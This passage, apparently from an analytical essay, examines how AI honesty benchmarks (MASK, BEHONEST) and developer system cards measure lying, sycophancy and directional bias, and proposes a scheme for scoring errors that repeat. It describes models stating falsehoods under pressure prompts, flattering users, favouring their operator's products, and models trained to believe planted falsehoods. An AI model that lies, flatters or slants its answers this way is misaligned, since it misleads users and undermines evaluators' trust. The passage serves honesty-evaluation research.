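Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted a rule, the share of workers who made the best choice rose with practice, even if Marvin was right about some of those objects. The share stayed close to 50% when Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others. Teams also did worse when the rule was more complicated or the objects had more visible features.

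This is direct evidence that people can work better with a system whose errors are predictable, but the payments may explain part of the difference. When Marvin was always right outside the rule, workers earned 4 cents for accepting its answer there. When it was wrong 15% of the time, they earned only 1 cent on average ($0.85\times4 - 0.15\times16$), so they had less reason to learn the rule.

The conditions may also have had different error rates. Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with the same accuracy can lead to different team performance, but in describing the experiment they do not say that accuracy stayed the same when they varied randomness. If a quarter of the objects fitted the rule in both conditions, Marvin would be wrong 25% of the time under the strict rule and 32.5% of the time under the looser one. The extra errors could then account for some of the extra difficulty.

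*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, did match error rates but had no group with random errors. It showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw diagrams. Participants saw one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

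Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more. Participants could notice the rule behind both patterns of failure, so the result doesn't show how they would have reacted to failures without a pattern. Anthis and colleagues recommend that future experiments also vary how easily people can learn the pattern.

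The bids also suggest that people don't adjust their reliance much even when they can see the errors. Someone who expected a 90% chance of success should have bid up to 45 cents, and someone who expected 50% should have bid up to 25. The average bids differed by only 6 cents. This comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability.

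### Why agreement is hard to notice

Bansal and colleagues' workers learned to recognize Marvin's errors, whereas Glickman and Sharot's participants adopted the biased algorithm's errors. One likely reason is that the workers got feedback. They gained or lost money after each decision, while the people estimating dots saw only the algorithm's answer, not the correct percentage. The workers could also look for a pattern in the objects' visible features. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that feedback made the difference.

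People often find out late, or never, that a chatbot gave them a bad answer. A programmer whose software fails to install a package finds out within seconds that something is wrong. A person who takes bad advice about a friend may not find out for months, and if the friend goes silent, that could have many explanations. A voter who reads a slanted summary of a policy may never learn that it was slanted.

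Sycophancy is harder still to work around, although it follows a simple rule. The assistant is wrong whenever it agrees with a user who is wrong. Marvin's workers could use their rule because they could see whether an object was small and round. Users of a sycophantic assistant can't do the same, because they need the assistant to tell them whether they are wrong.

A long run of agreement should make a user suspicious, but how suspicious depends on her confidence in her own judgement. Suppose an accurate assistant agrees with her only when she is right, while a sycophantic one always agrees. If she knows she is right 70% of the time, ten agreements in a row are about 35 times as likely from the sycophantic assistant ($1/0.7^{10}$). If she thinks she is right 95% of the time, she will calculate that they are only 1.7 times as likely ($1/0.95^{10}$), so the more she overestimates her judgement,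 the less reason she will see to be suspicious.

Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the approving and critical assistants as objective or fair about equally often, and some said the approving one had given them an "honest assessment". An assistant that contradicted users at random would probably annoy them sooner, because they would notice when it was wrong about things they knew. A user can check for consistent approval more quickly by describing the same quarrel from the other person's side in a new conversation and seeing whether the assistant changes sides.

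## What honesty benchmarks record, and how they could score direction

A user can check one assistant for unwarranted approval, but a benchmark can compare many models' scores on the same questions. The honesty benchmarks MASK and BEHONEST treat repeated answers in nearly opposite ways. MASK treats a repeated answer as the model's belief, and a statement must contradict that belief to count as a lie. BEHONEST rewards repetition itself as a part of honesty.

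### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Ren and colleagues built MASK from 1,500 examples and kept 500 of them private, to detect models that do well only on the public ones. Each example pairs a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%), with a human-written "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state something false.

The model first responds to the pressure prompt. The evaluator then asks about the same fact three times without pressure, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them. If the statement under pressure differs from the neutral answer, the example counts as a lie. If the neutral answer differs from the truth, it counts as inaccurate. In a check of 150 examples, this automated procedure agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

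If the model's neutral answers conflict, the researchers record "no belief" and do not count anything it says under pressure as a lie. They also avoid pressure prompts that offer new evidence, because a changed answer might then reflect a changed belief rather than a lie.

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of all examples that count as lies, so a model gets full credit when it evades the question or has no stable belief. This can make an inconsistent model look honest. For example, a small model might have a stable belief on 60 of 100 examples and contradict it on 30, while a large one has a stable belief on 90 and contradicts it on 40. The small model would score 70% and the large one 60%, even though the small model lies on 50% of the examples where it has a stable belief and the large one on 44%.

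This may affect one of the paper's main findings. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also gave consistent neutral answers more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict, which could explain part of the fall in honesty.

MASK can also count random error as lying. Suppose a model answers 11% in 80% of its samples and 15% in the rest, and pressure has no effect on it. The probability that three neutral answers match and the answer under pressure differs is $0.8^3\times0.2 + 0.2^3\times0.8$, or about 11%. An evaluator could estimate how often this happens by asking the neutral question a fourth time and scoring that answer as if it had been given under pressure.

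The score does not record the direction of a lie. It also misses much political slant, because Ren and colleagues exclude disputed questions and count only false statements, not omissions. But their data already allow a rough split between systematic and random errors. A stable false belief is a repeated error, while the "no belief" cases include questions that the model answers inconsistently.

### Consistency as a part of honesty

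Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BEHONEST*, divide honesty into knowing the limits of one's knowledge, not deceiving, and being consistent. They argue that an honest model should "remain steadfast, not wavering due to irrelevant conditions". A model that got half the questions wrong would still score perfectly on all four of their consistency tests if it never changed its answers.

| What the test does | What it measures | Result for the model that never changes |
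|---|---|---|
| Changes the spacing, capitals or punctuation of the prompt | Gap between the highest and lowest accuracy | 0 points (best possible) |
| Adds worked examples whose answer is always A | Share of accuracy lost | 0% (best possible) |
| Asks whether the model's own answer is reasonable | How often it endorses the answer | 100% |
| Doubts the answer and suggests a wrong one | How often it keeps its first answer | 100% |

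The last test can penalise an improvement, because a model that corrects a wrong answer when the user expresses doubt loses credit for consistency. Chern and colleagues found some such corrections, although doubt lowered overall accuracy for all nine models.

The tests also measure different things. Llama3-70b endorsed 94.4% of its own answers but kept 33.6% of them when a user disagreed, while GPT-4o endorsed 87.0% and kept 94.2% when challenged. To combine the tests, the researchers rescaled each one so that the best of the nine models scored 100 and the worst scored 0. In the test of prompt format, the gap in accuracy was 2.12 points for the best model and 6.5 for the worst, so rescaling stretched a difference of less than 5 points over the whole scale. Because each scale depends on the best and worst models, adding a tenth model could change the scores of the other nine.

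A model whose neutral answers vary loses credit in BEHONEST, but in MASK the same variation keeps it from being counted as lying. Chern and colleagues acknowledge that BEHONEST doesn't distinguish inconsistency caused by dishonesty from inconsistency caused by the way language models generate text. MASK's use of consistency is easier to defend because stable answers are evidence that a model has something like a belief, though they can't show that the belief is true or that the model will state it when it has a reason not to.

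### What developers report

In a system card, a developer describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, contains several measures of directional error, but most of them are outside its section on honesty.

| Measure | Direction it records | Uncertainty | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | How unequally the model treats two sides, but not which side it favours | Not stated in the discussion | Bias |
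| Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) | Towards or away from social stereotypes | Single figures | Bias |
| Sycophancy | Towards the user | 95% interval | Misleading users |
| Factual questions (AA-Omniscience) | None | Not stated in the discussion | Honesty |
| MASK | Away from the model's own belief | 95% interval | Honesty |

BBQ comes closest to scoring the direction of errors. Its questions are about attributes such as age, race and disability. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are at a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. Without more information, the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is positive if most errors match stereotypes and negative if most go against them.

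When the text did contain the answer, Claude Opus 5 was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Its bias score was slightly further from zero, at −2.00% compared with −1.37%, but Anthropic gives no margin of error for either measure, so the change in bias may be due to chance. In one example, the text said that a family on welfare had skipped a school meeting and a wealthier family had attended. When asked which family ignored their children's education, the model replied that it could not tell.

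Anthropic measures sycophancy with an automated audit that runs about 1,600 scenarios twice each. The 95% interval shows how precisely the audit estimates the average, but not whether a scenario that produced flattery in the first run did so again in the second. A separate score for "behavior consistency" measures how similar the model's behaviour is across re-runs, but Anthropic uses it to judge how reliable the audit is, and an assistant that flattered users in every run would score well. Reporting how often flattery recurred in the same scenario would be more informative, and the two runs already provide the data.

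A test that measures errors in only one direction can also reward overcorrection. Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell markedly in Claude Sonnet 5, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, its term for a tone that is too discouraging or moralising. Tests of false premises have a similar weakness. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 77.2% of the false premises in users' questions. A model that rejected every premise would score 100%, so the test needs a matching set of true premises.

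Claude Opus 5 answered more factual questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.8 and also gave more wrong answers, because it abstained less. Anthropic's separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions show this, but they don't show whether the wrong answers would recur. The same article reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, which are also total rates. Up to 5.8% of responses contained incorrect information with web browsing and 10.9% without it.

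Mowshowitz reports in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tested the model for hallucinations on real conversations that users had flagged. Such conversations are more realistic than invented questions, but they over-represent errors that users notice. A user who holds a false belief is unlikely to flag an answer that agrees with it, so a sample like this probably contains too few sycophantic errors.

MASK scores have improved greatly since Ren and colleagues' tests, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples and Grok 2 on 63%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty score of 95.4%, meaning it lied on 4.6%. Anthropic used only public examples, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Its test of Claude Opus 5 had 904 examples, which gives a score near 95% a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so a one-point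 difference between recent models may mean little.

### A fuller report

The following scheme combines methods from the studies described so far and is not an established standard. An evaluator would ask each question several times in several wordings, repeat some questions with paired prompts, and ask other models all the same questions. The evaluator would then report four kinds of result.

The first is the total error rate, with abstentions counted separately. The second is the part of the error that survives repetition and rewording. If $q_{ia}$ and $q'_{ia}$ are the probabilities that the model gives wrong answer $a$ to question $i$ under two different wordings, then for $n$ questions this part is

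$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_a q_{ia}\,q'_{ia}$$

averaged over all pairs of wordings. $R$ is the probability that two people who ask the same question in different words get the same false answer. The report would also give the signed shift towards each named interest or opinion, minus the shift in a control condition, and the model's chance-corrected agreement with other models.

Two hypothetical systems repeatedly answer the same 100 open-ended questions, and both are wrong 20% of the time. System A always gives the same wrong answer to each of 15 questions, and on another 10 it is wrong half the time, with a different wrong answer each time. System B always gives the same wrong answer to each of 5 questions, and on another 30 it is wrong half the time, also with varying wrong answers.

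| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20% | 20% |
| Same wrong answer under two wordings ($R$) | 15% | 5% |
| Shift towards the user's stated view, above control | +1 point | +14 points |
| Shift towards the operator's products, above control | +6 points | 0 points |
| Chance-corrected agreement with a third model | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The agreement scores assume that the third model is also right 80% of the time and gives the same answer as A on 77% of questions and as B on 68%. Two independent models would both be right on 64% of questions and would rarely give the same wrong answer to an open-ended question, so the score is $(0.77-0.64)/0.36$ for A and $(0.68-0.64)/0.36$ for B.

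A user who gets a wrong answer from A and rephrases the question will get the same wrong answer three times in four, compared with one time in four for B. The third model is also more likely to repeat A's mistakes. But a user who starts with a false belief is better off with A, because B is much more likely to repeat that belief. Combining these results into a single score requires deciding how much each problem matters, which depends on who is using the system and for what.

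### How the scheme could mislead

A developer could make system A's errors look less systematic without correcting any of them. Repeated errors make up 15 of its 20 points of error, or 75%. Adding 10 points of scattered error would lower that share to 50%, but the system would be worse and would still repeat every falsehood. The report should therefore give the amounts beside the share, as with error-incoherence.

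Even the amount of repeated error can fall without any gain in accuracy. If A gave its usual wrong answer to the 15 questions only 70% of the time and otherwise gave one of many other wrong answers, $R$ would drop from 15% to about 7% ($15\times0.7^2$), while the total error rate stayed at 20%. This would help somewhat, because people who ask twice would notice more of the errors. But if the new wrong answers all favoured the operator's products too, A would mislead people in the same direction with a wider variety of answers, and only the signed shift would show this.

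The signed shift covers only the directions that evaluators think to test. An assistant could favour landlords over tenants for years unnoticed if evaluators tested only for bias towards political parties and the user's opinion. To look for unexpected directions, an evaluator could read the wrong answers to half the questions, form a hypothesis about whom they favour, and test it on the other half. Testing it on the same half would prove little, since any set of errors contains some pattern by chance.

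Testing many directions creates false alarms. If an evaluator tests 40 independent directions at the usual 5% level and the system leans in none of them, two will look significant on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Dividing the 5% by 40 keeps that chance below 5%, but each shift must then be about 1.6 times as large to count as significant, so small leans are harder to detect. Retesting any suspicious direction on new questions avoids some of this loss.

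The uncertainty also depends much more on the number of questions than on the number of answers. If an evaluator asked A each of the 100 questions ten times and treated the 1,000 answers as independent, the 20% error rate would appear to have a standard error of 1.3 points. The correct figure is about 3.7, because ten copies of the same wrong answer provide almost no information about how the system would do on other questions. For B, whose errors vary more, it is about 3.0. An evaluator can calculate these figures simply by resampling whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together. The evaluator should also keep together questions that come from the same article or concern the same law.

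A biased answer key can make an accurate model appear biased. Suppose the key for 100 factual questions about politics is wrong on six, each time in favour of the left. A model that answers every question correctly would appear to make six errors, all favouring the right. The signed shift between paired prompts avoids this problem because it needs no key.

An evaluator who sees an unexpected lean should recheck the answer key for all the questions that favour either side. Someone who rechecks only the six that favour the right will find mistakes only there, and could slant a balanced key. Reviewers with different political views could check every question on which a model disagrees with the key, without knowing which model it was or which side each correction would help.

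### Honesty, or accuracy and fairness

None of the scheme's results refers to what a system believes. Whether they belong in an honesty evaluation is therefore open to dispute.

One argument for classing systematic errors under accuracy and fairness, rather than honesty, is that honesty is a relation between statements and beliefs, so repeating a sincere mistake does not make it dishonest. Ren and colleagues warn of a practical danger in mixing accuracy with honesty. They cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic defined its honesty tests as checking whether a model gives "accurate and factual information". In their own tests, accuracy rose with training computation while honesty fell, so a combined score could have hidden the fall.

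There is also a case for keeping political slant under fairness rather than honesty. A fairness test has to define what counts as equal, so others can criticize its standard. Calling a slanted answer dishonest implies that the neutral point is a matter of fact, and lets whoever sets that point accuse opponents of lying.

The best argument for including directional errors under honesty is that if developers only have to stop a model from contradicting its beliefs, they have an incentive to train it to believe convenient falsehoods. MASK would rate a model trained on planted falsehoods, like the one in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, as honest when it repeated them. People don't usually accept sincere belief as a defence from each other either. If all of a financial adviser's mistakes favour the funds that pay her commission, her clients have reason to doubt her honesty, even if she has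 convinced herself that her advice is right.

Evans and colleagues proposed a negligence standard, which is a possible middle position because it doesn't depend on what the AI believes. On its own, though, it doesn't account for the direction of errors.

Current practice follows neither view closely. Anthropic's honesty section for Claude Opus 5 includes factual accuracy, which Ren and colleagues would exclude, but leaves out sycophancy and political slant. The audit scores "self-serving bias", meaning favourable treatment of the model or its developer, under another heading. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also appears to treat self-serving bias and honesty in separate sections, judging by the contents of Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). BEHONEST, by contrast, counts sycophancy as a form of deception.

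Both sides of the disagreement can call a shopping assistant dishonest if it gives a kettle's correct boiling time when asked neutrally but a shorter one when trying to sell the kettle. A wrong boiling time that favours nobody is a problem of accuracy, however often the assistant repeats it. An assistant that gives the flattering figure even under neutral questioning is harder to classify. An evaluator could apply the counterfactual test that Evans and colleagues proposed for lies by naming a rival company as the operator. If the assistant then understates the boiling time of the rival's kettle instead, the argument for treating the falsehood as a matter of honesty is much stronger.
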